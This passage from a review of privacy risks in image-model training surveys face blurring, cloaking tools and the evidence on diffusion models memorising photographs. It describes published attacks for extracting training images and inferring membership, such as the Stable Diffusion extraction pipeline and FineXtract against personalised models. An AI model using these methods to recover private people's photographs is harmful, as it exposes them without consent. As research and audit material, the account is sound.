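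Even the three successful methods have drawbacks. Two of them, TI-DIM and TIP-IM, add faint noise that misleads recognition software, but a friend could still recognise the person in the picture. The third, CIAGAN, replaces the whole face but distorts it so much that the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth scored only 0.08 out of 1 for agreement with the original. Wei and colleagues attribute the other methods' weak results to testing against a single, often outdated recogniser. DiffAM, for example, adds synthetic make-up that its developers had tuned to fool four older recognisers, and it worked poorly against newer ones.

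The detector can matter more than the treatment. If it finds a share $r$ of the faces, and recognisers still match a share $m$ of the treated ones, the share of faces left exposed is at most

$$(1 - r) + r\,m$$

SCRFD, with a recall of 90.53%, misses about 9.5% of faces, and these would remain exposed even if the treatment were perfect. With the worst synthetic result from the 2025 test, 1.7% of the detected faces would also remain exposed, bringing the total to as much as 11%. The actual share would be smaller, since some missed faces are too small for anyone to recognise.

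### Recognition without a face

Covering the face of the woman at Whitby with a solid mask would not hide her from someone who knew her coat and had heard about her trip. The caption gives the place and month, and any companions in the picture narrow the search further. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people and programs identified individuals whose faces were hidden, presumably from clues such as height and clothing. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose shirt shows his team and number, but they exclude such clues from their tests. Wei and colleagues also base their scores only on faces. A realistic test would give the attacker the whole picture and its caption.

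Hong and colleagues note that models trained on the blurred version of CommonPool could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance. The models may have learned to do this from bodies, clothes and surroundings, or from the faces that SCRFD missed.

Text in a picture is often the easiest clue to remove, if a program can find it. In *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to find private text. The user describes what counts as private, such as names and email addresses, and gives an example of each. The model returns the coordinates of a box around any matching text, and a program paints over it. The researchers scored the boxes by their overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect fit. For names, their models scored between 0.89 and 0.97, while Microsoft's Presidio,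 which also did badly on ultrasound scans, scored below 0.01.

Those scores probably overstate how well the new model works. The researchers made both the training and test pictures by printing invented details onto photographs and medical images in ordinary computer fonts. A creased name badge photographed at an angle is harder to read, and the test did not measure how well the model handles one. The system also does not hide faces, so a developer would have to combine it with a method that does.

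### The cost to usefulness

Yang and colleagues tested whether hiding faces makes pictures less useful for training, using ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that was the standard benchmark for object recognition. Only three of its 1,000 categories describe people, but 17% of the pictures contained a face. The researchers trained 15 types of network on the original pictures, on versions with the faces blurred, and on versions with a grey patch over each face. When a network could make five guesses per picture, average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.6% with blurring and to 88.4% with patches.

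Accuracy fell most for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. Blurring reduced it by 8.9 percentage points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. Networks trained on the altered pictures still adapted to other tasks about as well as those trained on the originals. This broadly held even for recognising smiles and glasses, although the results varied between networks.

Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the comparison to larger models and more treatments. Their scores include MetaCLIP, a CLIP-style model that they trained from scratch on 2.1 billion captioned pictures:

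| Face treatment | ImageNet accuracy | MetaCLIP accuracy on ImageNet | Body pose score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.85 | 64.83 | 63.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 74.98 | 64.35 | 61.7 |
| One average colour per face | 75.36 | 64.83 | 61.2 |
| 4 × 4 blocks with noise | 75.33 | 64.67 | 61.4 |
| Black box | 75.09 | 64.38 | 61.0 |

In this table, blurring preserves the most usefulness only for body pose, although the researchers conclude that it does so overall. Filling the face with its average colour lowered scores less than blurring did in both ImageNet tests, and it resisted their reversal attack. Most of the differences are under one point, so a developer training a general image model has little reason to prefer blurring except that it looks nicer.

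Hiding a face removes more useful information when the face itself is the subject. A doctor, for example, may want software to read a patient's pulse from faint changes in skin colour on video. Wei and colleagues found that most of the synthetic methods destroyed this signal, even when they preserved apparent age and expression. The two methods that preserved the signal best were also the two that failed to hide anyone's identity.

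### Cloaking

These treatments all depend on whoever prepares the data, whereas cloaking lets people protect their own photographs before posting them. A cloaking tool makes small changes to a picture's pixels until known recognisers give the face a misleading embedding. A company that collects the cloaked pictures then builds a false template of the person, which should fail to match an ordinary photograph of her taken in the street. Academic researchers released one such tool, Fawkes, in 2020, and users downloaded it more than 500,000 times. A rival, LowKey, followed in 2021.

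The main objection to cloaking is that users must choose their cloak before they post a picture and cannot change it once a company has copied the picture (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*). The company chooses its recogniser afterwards and can keep replacing it. The cloak therefore has to fool every future recogniser for as long as the person's face stays recognisable, which may be decades.

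The researchers tested this on photographs of 530 celebrities. They cloaked all of one person's "posted" pictures, and asked a recogniser to name that person in ordinary ones. Against a standard recogniser the cloaks worked fairly well, raising the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then tried two responses open to a company:

- **Training against the cloak.** The company runs the public tool on pictures of other people and trains its recogniser to ignore the changes. After this, cloaked users were no harder to identify than anyone else.
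- **Waiting.** The company applies a newer recogniser to the pictures it already has. Fawkes failed against MagFace, published eight months after the tool's release. LowKey withstood MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP.

One possible reply from defenders of cloaking is that the tools can be kept updated. Fawkes's makers released an update in April 2021 that caused a 100% error rate in the recogniser it targeted. But the update could not change pictures that companies had already collected. When half of a person's pictures had the old cloak and half the new one, the error rate was only 6%.

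Another idea is to vary each user's cloak in a secret, random way, so that a company cannot learn to undo it by training on photographs it has cloaked itself. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that designing such a cloak is an open problem, and that it would still not stop a company that waits for better facial recognition models.

A third difficulty is that a single uncloaked picture of someone can greatly weaken the protection, and friends post pictures too. *FoggySight* (2020) is one of several proposals for users to alter their photographs collectively to protect each other. The critics answer that a company can use only pictures posted before the first cloaking tools appeared, which already cover most adults.

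A company might also hesitate to adopt a cloak-resistant recogniser if it were less accurate for people who don't cloak their photographs. The researchers addressed this by running the resistant recogniser only when the more accurate one had low confidence in its result, which happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures.

People who disguise themselves in front of the camera, with patterned glasses or make-up, have an advantage in timing because they can adapt the disguise to the recogniser in use that day. But they would have to wear it wherever there might be a camera.

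The 2021 experiments used curated collections of pictures and one cloaked user at a time, which may have made recognition easier for the company. But the pictures were already aligned and the same size, so the cloaks were not tested against a company's own unknown processing. The argument about timing does not depend on those details, and the newer evidence supports it. In Wei and colleagues' test, two basic forms of the pixel changes behind cloaking hid only 8% of faces from modern recognisers. Cloaking can still work against a company with an old recogniser, and it is most useful to someone with no earlier pictures online, such as a small child. It does harm if it persuades people to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

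### Protecting private photo collections

Recent cloaking research also tries to protect people whose photographs are used to retrain a model. With DreamBooth, anyone can train an image generator on a few pictures of a person and then produce new images of them. *Location Matters* (2026) presents a cloak against this. When the attacker trained on cloaked pictures, 89% of the generated images contained no detectable face. After mild JPEG compression (a quality setting of 85), the figure fell to 3%. Halving the size of the pictures weakened the cloak almost as much.

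Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DP²-VL*, address a similar threat from vision-language models. Their imagined attacker collects photographs of a person, adds captions with the person's name, belongings and relationships, and trains an open model on them. Anyone who later shows the model a new photograph of that person can ask who it is. The proposed defence alters each picture so that the model's embedding of it points in the opposite direction. The researchers tested it on ten people, with about 25 pictures of each, and measured how often the model revealed who they were:

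| Share of pictures protected | After a request to describe the picture | After a direct question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 95% |
| 40% | 84% | 85% |
| 60% | 59% | 76% |
| 80% | 51% | 66% |
| All | 2% | 7% |

Leaving a fifth of the pictures unprotected restored much of the attacker's original success, which is a problem for anyone whose relatives also post photographs of them. The defence withstood processing better than the DreamBooth cloak. With every picture protected, the attacker's success rate rose from 2% to 24% after heavy JPEG compression, 28% after cleaning with a diffusion model and 32% after a strong blur. However, the researchers prepared the protected pictures separately for each model they tested. In practice, a photo owner would have to guess which model an attacker will use, and would face the same problem with later models as a Fawkes user.

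A simpler safeguard is to warn people before they post. *PriCBMs* (Pei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lists the kinds of private information visible in a photograph. A language model generated visual clues for each kind, and the program compares these clues with the whole picture and with its separate regions. Users can see which clues led to a warning, and the program labels a picture safe only if it finds no private information of any kind. On two test collections, it outperformed the other methods the researchers compared it with. The warning goes to the person posting the picture, so a stranger in the background still depends on that person's judgement.

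## Testing whether a model has memorised photographs

The direct way to find out which training photographs a model can reproduce is to try to extract them from it. Auditing the training set and blurring the faces in it does not show this. An extraction test needs a rule for when an output counts as a copy, and the published results depend heavily on that rule.

### When an output counts as a copy

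In the conference version of *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which lists Carlini rather than Nasr as first author, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a training image $x$ extractable if some efficient method that does not receive $x$ produces an output $\hat{x}$ within a set distance of it. They measure the distance pixel by pixel:

$$\ell_2(x,\hat{x}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}$$

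Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers set the limit at 0.15, a typical difference of about 38 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Saving a picture as a JPEG at quality 50 changes it by only about 0.02.

A test for memorisation must recover a photograph without using that photograph. Someone who already has a photograph can search for numerical inputs that make a generator draw it, even if nobody used the photograph in training, so a successful search does not show that the model memorised it.

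Stable Diffusion generated a new portrait of Barack Obama at a distance of more than 0.3 from every training image, so the portrait does not count as extracted, no matter how recognisable it is.

Pixel distance can mistake ordinary pictures for copies. Carlini and colleagues trained small models on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny labelled pictures, and looked for outputs within 0.05 of a training image. Nearly all the outputs they found were plain blue skies or green landscapes. The researchers therefore compared each distance with the average distance to the 50 nearest training images. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest match but about as close to many other skies. A genuine copy was 0.07 from its original, while almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away.

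Missing a real copy may be a more common error than flagging a false one. A copy that has shifted slightly or changed colour can differ greatly from the original in its pixels, though anyone would recognise it. Many researchers now compare embeddings instead, using SSCD, a network built to detect copied images. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) examined 1,826 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from prompts known to trigger 61 memorised images. Only 39 of the pictures were copies at the pixel level, and they came from just five of the 61 images. Most of the remaining copying was in the layout.

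### Extracting photographs from Stable Diffusion

The founding study of extraction from large image generators is that of Carlini and colleagues. Their test of Stable Diffusion had five steps:

1. They computed a CLIP embedding for each of the 160 million training images and treated images with very similar embeddings as near-duplicates. Duplicated images are far more likely to be memorised.
2. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each caption, starting from different random noise every time. This produced 175 million pictures.
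3. They compared the 500 pictures for each caption with one another. A program cut each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching pair of tiles, because whole-picture distance had linked many pictures that merely shared a grey background.
4. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures all closely matched one another.
5. They compared the flagged pictures with the original training images to see which were real copies.

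Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so if many of the pictures for one caption look nearly the same, the model is probably reproducing something it has stored. The search uses the training images only to choose the captions and to make the final check.

The researchers found 94 images within the distance limit. They also checked the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs by eye and found 13 more near-copies that the distance rule had missed, for a total of 107. The preprint gave the total as 109, which later papers still repeat, but the researchers corrected this in the conference version. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58% of the extracted images. Another 17% showed products for sale, and 14% were logos or posters.

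The ranking was reliable at the top, where the researchers could pick out 50 memorised images with no false positives. But they found only one memorised image for every 1.6 million pictures generated.

Carlini and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to measure leakage, since a real attacker may not know the captions. Someone looking for the Whitby photograph would have to guess wording close to "My sister at Whitby harbour, August 2019". Most of the extracted images also had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, whereas a holiday snapshot may appear only once. The search deliberately concentrated on duplicated images, so it does not prove that photographs appearing once are safe.

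### Comparing Stable Diffusion with Imagen

The same researchers tested Imagen, a Google model that was not public, using the captions of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. They also checked whether either model had memorised outliers, meaning images whose embeddings are unusually far from those of their 1,000 nearest neighbours.

| Model and images targeted | Images tried | Copies found |
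|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, most duplicated | 350,000 | 94 |
| Imagen, most duplicated | 1,000 | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion, outliers | 10,000 | 0 |
| Imagen, outliers | 500 | 3 |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorises significantly more than Stable Diffusion, but the two models' rates on duplicated images cannot support that. Imagen's rate is 2.3%, about 85 times Stable Diffusion's 0.027%, but the rates come from different kinds of sample. Imagen was tested on its 1,000 most duplicated images, while Stable Diffusion was tested on 350,000, which reached much further down its duplication ranking. If all 94 of Stable Diffusion's copies came from its own top 1,000, the comparable rate would be 9.4%, four times Imagen's. If they were spread evenly, it would be 0.027%. A fair comparison needs the number of copies in Stable Diffusion's top 1,000, and even then the two training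 sets would have different amounts of duplication.

The outlier results are easier to compare, but the numbers are tiny. Of the 500 most extreme outliers for each model, Imagen reproduced three and Stable Diffusion none. If both models were equally likely to reproduce an outlier, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three copies came from Imagen. The three images had no duplicates in the training set, so a large model can memorise a picture that appears only once.

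### Membership inference

Membership inference means testing whether a given image was in the training set. This may be possible even when the model cannot reproduce the image. The simplest method uses the training loss. A model usually predicts the noise added to its training pictures slightly more accurately than the noise added to other pictures, so a low loss suggests that a picture was in the set.

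But some pictures, such as a plain sky, have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by training 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For any picture, they could then compare the losses of models that had trained on it with those of models that had not. To judge a new model, they checked which group its loss on the picture resembled more.

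The attack also depends on the amount of noise, because the guess is easy for any picture with very little noise and too hard with a great deal. The attack worked best between steps 50 and 300 of the 1,000. At step 100 it identified 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It detected far more pictures than could be extracted from the model, since about a million outputs yielded only 1,280 pictures, or 2.5% of CIFAR-10.

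Even with a 1% false positive rate, false matches can outnumber true ones when few of the photographs tested were in the training set. If a picture agency tested an archive of 100,000 photographs, of which 100 were in the training set, the attack would correctly flag about 71 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 999 others. Averaging over repeated draws of noise and mirrored copies raised the share of training photographs found from 7% to 44% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

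These results are for small models. Training one large generator costs millions of dollars, so training 16 more just to test it would be too expensive. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, used attacks that need no extra models. The comparable attack on diffusion models trained on ImageNet identified 6.38% of training pictures at a 1% false positive rate.

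The researchers mainly studied a different type of generator, the image autoregressive model, which builds a picture in pieces and predicts each piece from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts words. The best result against these models was 94.57%. The researchers also needed as few as four pictures from a collection to tell whether one of these models had trained on it, compared with at least 200 for diffusion models. That would help a photographer who suspects that a developer used their portfolio, provided they also have similar pictures that the developer certainly did not use.

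Kowalczuk and colleagues report extracting 698 training images from the largest autoregressive model they tested, but their attack starts by giving the model part of each image. By Carlini and colleagues' definitions, this is reconstruction, which is weaker than extraction. The attack would suit someone who has a cropped photograph and wants the rest. It recovered 36 images from a second model and only 5 from a third, which contains a small diffusion model.

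### Extraction from personalised models

People who personalise an image generator with DreamBooth, or with a lighter method called LoRA, often share the resulting model online. Its training set may be only a handful of photographs of one person, so a leak could expose a large proportion of them.

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, present an attack called FineXtract. It needs the personalised model and the public model it was made from, both of which anyone can usually download. At each step of generation, the program asks both models to guess the noise and exaggerates the difference between them:

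$$\epsilon_q = \epsilon_{\theta'} + (w-1)(\epsilon_{\theta'} - \epsilon_\theta)$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the original model's prediction, $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ is the personalised model's, and $w$ is a number greater than 1. The difference between the predictions reflects what the extra training changed, so exaggerating it pushes the output towards the personal photographs. The full method also uses the training caption. The program generates 50 pictures for every training picture, groups similar ones, and picks the most typical from each group.

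The researchers summarise the result as about 20% of the training images in most cases. That figure hides a wide range, because it depends on the type of picture, the personalisation method and the SSCD score required for a match:

| Training pictures | Method | Score above 0.7 | Score above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, 10 per artist | DreamBooth | 6% | 22% |
| Paintings, 10 per artist | LoRA | 1% | 5% |
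| Objects, 4 to 6 pictures each | DreamBooth | 25% | 45% |
| Objects, 4 to 6 pictures each | LoRA | 4% | 18% |
| Models shared online | DreamBooth | 13% | 38% |
| Models shared online | LoRA | 2% | 11% |

Wu and colleagues describe 0.7 as strict success and 0.6 as loose success. By the strict standard, LoRA models leaked little. Ordinary prompting followed by the same sorting recovered at most 3% by that standard, so testing a personalised model only with prompts will underestimate the risk.

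The last two rows cover only ten models from the sharing site Hugging Face, chosen because their training pictures were available. The controlled tests used paintings and objects, so there is no separate figure for faces. The attack also relies on knowing the training caption, although the researchers could partly recover captions from the model. Training pictures became harder to recover as their number grew. These limits do not make it safe to publish a DreamBooth model of a private person, because it is trained on a handful of photographs and so is closer to the objects in the table than to the paintings.

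### Finding copies without the captions

An attacker who does not know the training captions can try ordinary phrases. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) focuses on phrases that online shops use. Print-on-demand shops place thousands of designs on the same photograph of a T-shirt, a rug or a room, so the training set contains many copies of it that differ in only one region. A model can memorise the fixed part, which researchers call a template.

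The team took 108 product phrases from archived shop pages, added words such as "floral" or "blue", and generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They hid the region that would carry the design, searched the rest of each picture for matches, and traced many of the matches to shop photographs. Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one template, and the team identified 67 in all.

One prompt, "blue Unisex T-Shirt", produced the face of a real person who had modelled the shirt. Earlier extractions of people had mostly relied on the person's name. With a prompt like this one, a user who wasn't looking for anyone in particular could receive a real stranger's face without knowing it. A test that compares whole images may miss the copied face because the shirt's design is new. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of current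 detection methods and proposes measuring memorised regions separately.

Prompting with a product phrase still requires guessing what is in the training data. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, describe a search that needs no text. The program starts from any picture or from pure noise. It adds a controlled amount of noise, has the model remove it, and repeats the process on the result for up to 10,000 cycles. With too little noise, the pictures collapse into plain colours or stripes. With more, they change from cycle to cycle but sometimes settle on one that keeps returning. The program detects this when successive results have a cosine similarity close to 1.

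In one run on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the process stayed on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, then moved to a room with a white sofa. Reverse image searches led to shops that use both rooms to display prints. Other runs recovered logos, golf bags and the "image unavailable" notice of a photo-hosting site.

The researchers also tested pictures that earlier studies had extracted. They used a known caption to reach the memorised image, then removed the caption and kept cycling. A portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, which Carlini and colleagues had extracted, remained for another 1,000 cycles in four of five runs. But two other images known to be memorised disappeared in all five runs, so an image that disappears may still be memorised.

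Cyclic denoising is promising for auditors who have a model but not its training data. All the experiments, including many that were not aimed at extraction, took under 1,000 hours on a single graphics processor. The method's value for privacy is less certain, because the images it recovered without captions were mostly shop pictures and logos, and it recovered the photographs of named people using captions that were already known. Sharma and Martiniani have not measured what share of a model's memorised images the method finds, and they tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a small CIFAR-10 model. It also requires control over the noise, which ordinary online image services do not offer.

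### Models released in 2025 and 2026

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Evidence of memorisation in other large diffusion models is thin. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* states that nobody had shown it in those models, but this overlooks the Imagen result.

Majhi and Bagchi found that Stable Diffusion 2 copies templates. They could confirm no copies when they compared each output only with the image matched to its caption, but 1,184 of 1,576 outputs copied at least one image when they checked against all the candidates. Yarkoni and colleagues also report traces of template copying in Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in late 2024.

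Memorised images can persist in newer products because developers build on existing models. Majhi and Bagchi tested RealisticVision 5.1, a community model descended from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They confirmed 30 memorised images in it, 29 of which were also on their list for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A company that adopts such a model needs to test it even if the training data it adds is clean.

No one appears to have published an extraction test of a leading closed image generator from 2025 or 2026. The main closed model to have been tested is still Imagen, which Google's own researchers helped to test in 2022 and 2023. Outsiders could in principle repeat the Stable Diffusion test through a paid service, but they do not have the training captions, and 175 million pictures would cost $7 million at an assumed price of four cents each. The service might also block copies before the user sees them,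 in which case the test would measure the filter as well as the model.

The developer of a closed model can do this with much less computation. Majhi and Bagchi found that two generated pictures per candidate image were enough to match the results of their full audit, although they caution that this number may not hold for other models. A developer can also plant test images, known as canaries, in the training set and later compare the model's loss on them with its loss on similar images left out of training. When Carlini and colleagues tried this with pictures of random noise, some canaries reached the highest measurable exposure after appearing only twice. However, noise is a poor substitute for a family photograph, and a single round of training may underestimate leakage in a model that leaks less.

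### Reading a clean result

A tester who finds no copies should first ask how many the test could have found. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes an audit of about 2,500 pictures from each of two image generators. The audit flagged any picture that was closer to a training example than 99% of independent human artworks in the same style were to one another. It flagged fewer than 1% of the pictures, and the auditors attributed all of these matches to shared style. They concluded that text-to-image models create new images "rather than regurgitating training examples".

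The audit is reasonable evidence that ordinary use of those two models rarely produces copies, but it cannot support such a general conclusion. Even if all 500 pictures for each of the 107 images extracted from Stable Diffusion had been copies, they would have made up only 0.03% of the 175 million pictures generated. A random sample of 2,500 would contain fewer than one copy on average, so an audit of that size could easily have found none from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

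Majhi and Bagchi object that most memorisation tests use a fixed similarity threshold and give no error rate. They measured how closely each suspected image resembled pictures generated from its caption, and compared the result with that for control images tested in the same way with their own captions. They then chose a cut-off at which, on average, no more than 5% of the images on the final list would be false alarms. Pictures generated from a caption will resemble the image it describes even if the model has memorised nothing, so a test of whether they resembled it more than they resembled random images wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 control images.

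An audit based on the typical similarity of an image's outputs confirmed 36 of the 61 images that reverse image searches had already shown to be memorised. It missed images that the model copied only occasionally. An audit based on the most similar output confirmed about 46. The second version is better for someone worried about a private photograph, since a single copy may be enough to cause harm.

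The difference became larger when Majhi and Bagchi altered the prompts' embeddings in a way meant to suppress copying. The audit of typical outputs then confirmed no memorised images, yet between 9 and 21 of the 61 images, depending on the strength of the treatment, still had at least one output above the older similarity threshold of 0.5. *Finding DoRI* (2026) reports that small changes to a prompt's embedding brought copies back even after developers had cut the parts of a model thought to store those images. Anyone who downloads the model can make such changes, although a user typing into a text box cannot.

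Random sampling has the same limits here as in an audit of a training set. If a developer tests 10,000 training images at random and finds none memorised, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. In a training set of 160 million images, that would be 48,000 memorised images, and more if the test misses some copies. Testing the most duplicated images first finds copies more effectively, but finding none among them gives little evidence of whether the model has memorised rare photographs, such as the three outliers in Imagen.

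A developer could give the woman at Whitby a more specific answer by testing her photograph. It would generate pictures from the original caption and several variations, compare each result with the whole photograph and with her face, and run the same test on similar photographs that were never in the training set. If nothing matched, she would know that those prompts and settings had not produced a copy. The photograph could still have been in the training set, and a different prompt might reproduce it.

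## Why models memorise photographs and how to reduce it

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would copy its training photographs. Given a noisy picture $x_t$, the guess at the original with the lowest possible loss is a weighted average of all $n$ training photographs:

$$\hat{x}_0(x_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

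A photograph gets more weight the closer it is to the noisy picture. Under heavy noise, many photographs have similar weights, so their average is a blur. As the noise shrinks, almost all the weight moves to the nearest photograph, so the finished picture is a copy of it.

Working generators produce new pictures because their training stops well short of this perfect solution. They still copy some photographs, and researchers have linked the copying to duplicate training images, captions, model size and the length of training.

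### Photographs most at risk

A photograph with 100 copies in the training set counts 100 times in the loss, so fitting it exactly reduces the loss 100 times as much. Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least that many near-duplicates, but the search had favoured such images. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) gives cleaner evidence from a controlled experiment. A model trained on CIFAR-10 with one subset duplicated memorised the duplicated pictures and generalised from the rest. A model can therefore copy a few photographs closely even when most of its output is original.

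Evidence is mixed on whether models memorise unusual images more readily than common ones. According to one theory, a model learns common patterns first, then memorises odd pictures because they account for most of the remaining loss. The three outliers extracted from Imagen fit this theory. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They trained a model on 10,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick". At intervals during training, they generated 50,000 pictures and looked for copies of the training photographs. The model copied photographs with common combinations of labels earlier than those with rare ones. The researchers saw the same pattern in artificial data in which every item was unique.

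That experiment measured which faces a model memorises first, so the model may still memorise rare faces later. It also involved no captions, whereas the researchers who tested Imagen used a caption to retrieve each outlier. An unusual appearance alone now looks like a weak explanation for memorisation, and an unusual caption like a better one.

A caption such as "woman on a beach" fits thousands of pictures, so it gives the model little information about any one of them. But if a rare name appears with only one portrait, the name predicts that portrait exactly. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found specific captions to be a major cause of copying and traced some copies to individual trigger words.

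In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) used prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training image, and scored each output's similarity to that image with SSCD, the copy-detection network. Adding random words to the prompts cut the average score from 0.875 to 0.328 for copies of whole photographs, but only from 0.776 to 0.617 for templates, such as a shop's stock photograph of a T-shirt. A distinctive caption therefore matters most for copies of whole photographs, and plain product phrases can still reproduce a template.

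### Model size and training time

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) examine when copying begins. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs from CelebA and tracked the quality of the generated faces and the share that were copies. They counted a face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training photograph was at most a third of its distance to the second nearest.

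With a network of 4 million parameters, good faces appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs. Copies appeared later, at a time that grew in proportion to the number of photographs $n$:

$$\tau_{\text{gen}}\approx 100{,}000 \text{ steps},\qquad \tau_{\text{mem}}\approx 300\,n \text{ steps}$$

When trained on 1,000 photographs, the model makes good, original faces between roughly 100,000 and 300,000 training steps. With 10,000 photographs, that period extends to 3 million steps. With fewer than about 330, there is no such period because the model starts copying the photographs before it can make good faces.

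Larger training sets delay memorisation even when the model sees each photograph just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using every photograph at every step, so that all the models had seen each photograph equally often after the same number of steps. Their explanation is that the perfect solution changes sharply around each training photograph, while networks learn smooth patterns first and need much longer to fit sharp ones. They found the same two phases in a simplified network whose training they could analyse mathematically.

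In the same experiments, doubling the network's width halved the time it took to reach each phase. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) extended the comparison to networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters, trained on up to 16,384 pictures from CIFAR-10. They confirmed that memorisation time grows in proportion to the size of the training set and that larger models memorise sooner. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that larger models also still memorise at training-set sizes where smaller ones have begun to generalise. However, Marion and Wu's larger models also made better pictures, so a developer who shrinks a model to prevent copying sacrifices picture quality.

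Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that big commercial generators rarely copy because developers run out of training budget long before memorisation starts. This is persuasive for a photograph that appears once among hundreds of millions, but it does not explain the heavily duplicated images extracted from Stable Diffusion. The proportional rule describes training sets without deliberate duplication, and a photograph repeated 100 times is probably memorised much earlier than the rest. The rule also comes from small experiments, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about a billion parameters.

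The account fits the leaks from personalised models well, since a DreamBooth model combines a large network with a tiny training set, and both conditions favour copying. The step counts above do not apply, because the network is already trained when personalisation begins.

### How a prompt retrieves a stored image

Two studies from 2026 examine what happens inside Stable Diffusion when a prompt makes it reproduce a memorised image. Kim and No looked at the embeddings that the text encoder, CLIP, passes to the image network. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 there are always 77 of them: one for the start of the text, one for each word or word fragment, one for the end of the text, and padding to fill the remaining places.

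CLIP's training optimised only the end-of-text embedding to summarise the whole sentence. The software pads short prompts by repeating the end-of-text marker, so the image network receives many near-copies of that summary. Each memorised prompt known to Kim and No took up fewer than 40 positions, leaving more than 30 for padding.

The researchers collected 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a training image, blanked out different embeddings, and used SSCD to compare each result with the original output:

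| Embeddings blanked out | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| End of text only | 0.95 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.42 |
| Padding | 0.07 |
| End of text and padding | 0.04 |

Removing the padding, which had seemed to carry no meaning, changed the picture more than removing the words. When the researchers replaced the padding with exclamation marks, similarity fell to 0.14. Blanking out the end-of-text embedding as well reduced it to 0.08. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, these changes made almost no difference to how well the pictures matched the text.

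Kim and No go further and argue that Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes so few exact copies because it no longer pads prompts with the end-of-text marker. Others credit the removal of duplicates from its training data. Because the developers changed both the padding and the data, comparing the versions cannot separate the two explanations. Blanking out padding in a trained model shows how a prompt retrieves a stored image, but not why training stored it. Testing whether padding affects memorisation would require training two models on the same data with different padding.

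Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, studied the parts of the image network that read the text. Attention is the mechanism by which each region of the picture draws on some text embeddings more than others. Each attention layer contains several heads, which do this separately. The researchers ran the network with the prompt and with an empty prompt, and scored each head by how much its attention map changed:

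$$S = 1-\cos(A_{\text{prompt}},\,A_{\text{empty}})$$

For memorised images, a few heads in the first four of the 16 layers had unusually high scores. Turning off the three highest-scoring heads in a layer greatly reduced copying. Turning off three random heads had a moderate effect, and turning off the three lowest-scoring heads had almost none.

The researchers then built a gentler method that removes only the part of a head's output that the prompt has changed. Applied to the first four layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut average similarity to the training images from 0.51 to 0.16. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 0.30 to 0.26. Applying the method to all 16 layers cut similarity to 0.07, but the CLIP score fell to 0.17, so the pictures matched their prompts much less closely.

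These results show that the heads help to retrieve memorised images, but not that memorisation "lives" there, as the paper's title claims. Blocking the heads could prevent the model from retrieving an image stored elsewhere. *Finding DoRI* also casts doubt on the claim, because it brought copies back after developers had cut the parts thought to hold them.

### Removing duplicates and varying captions

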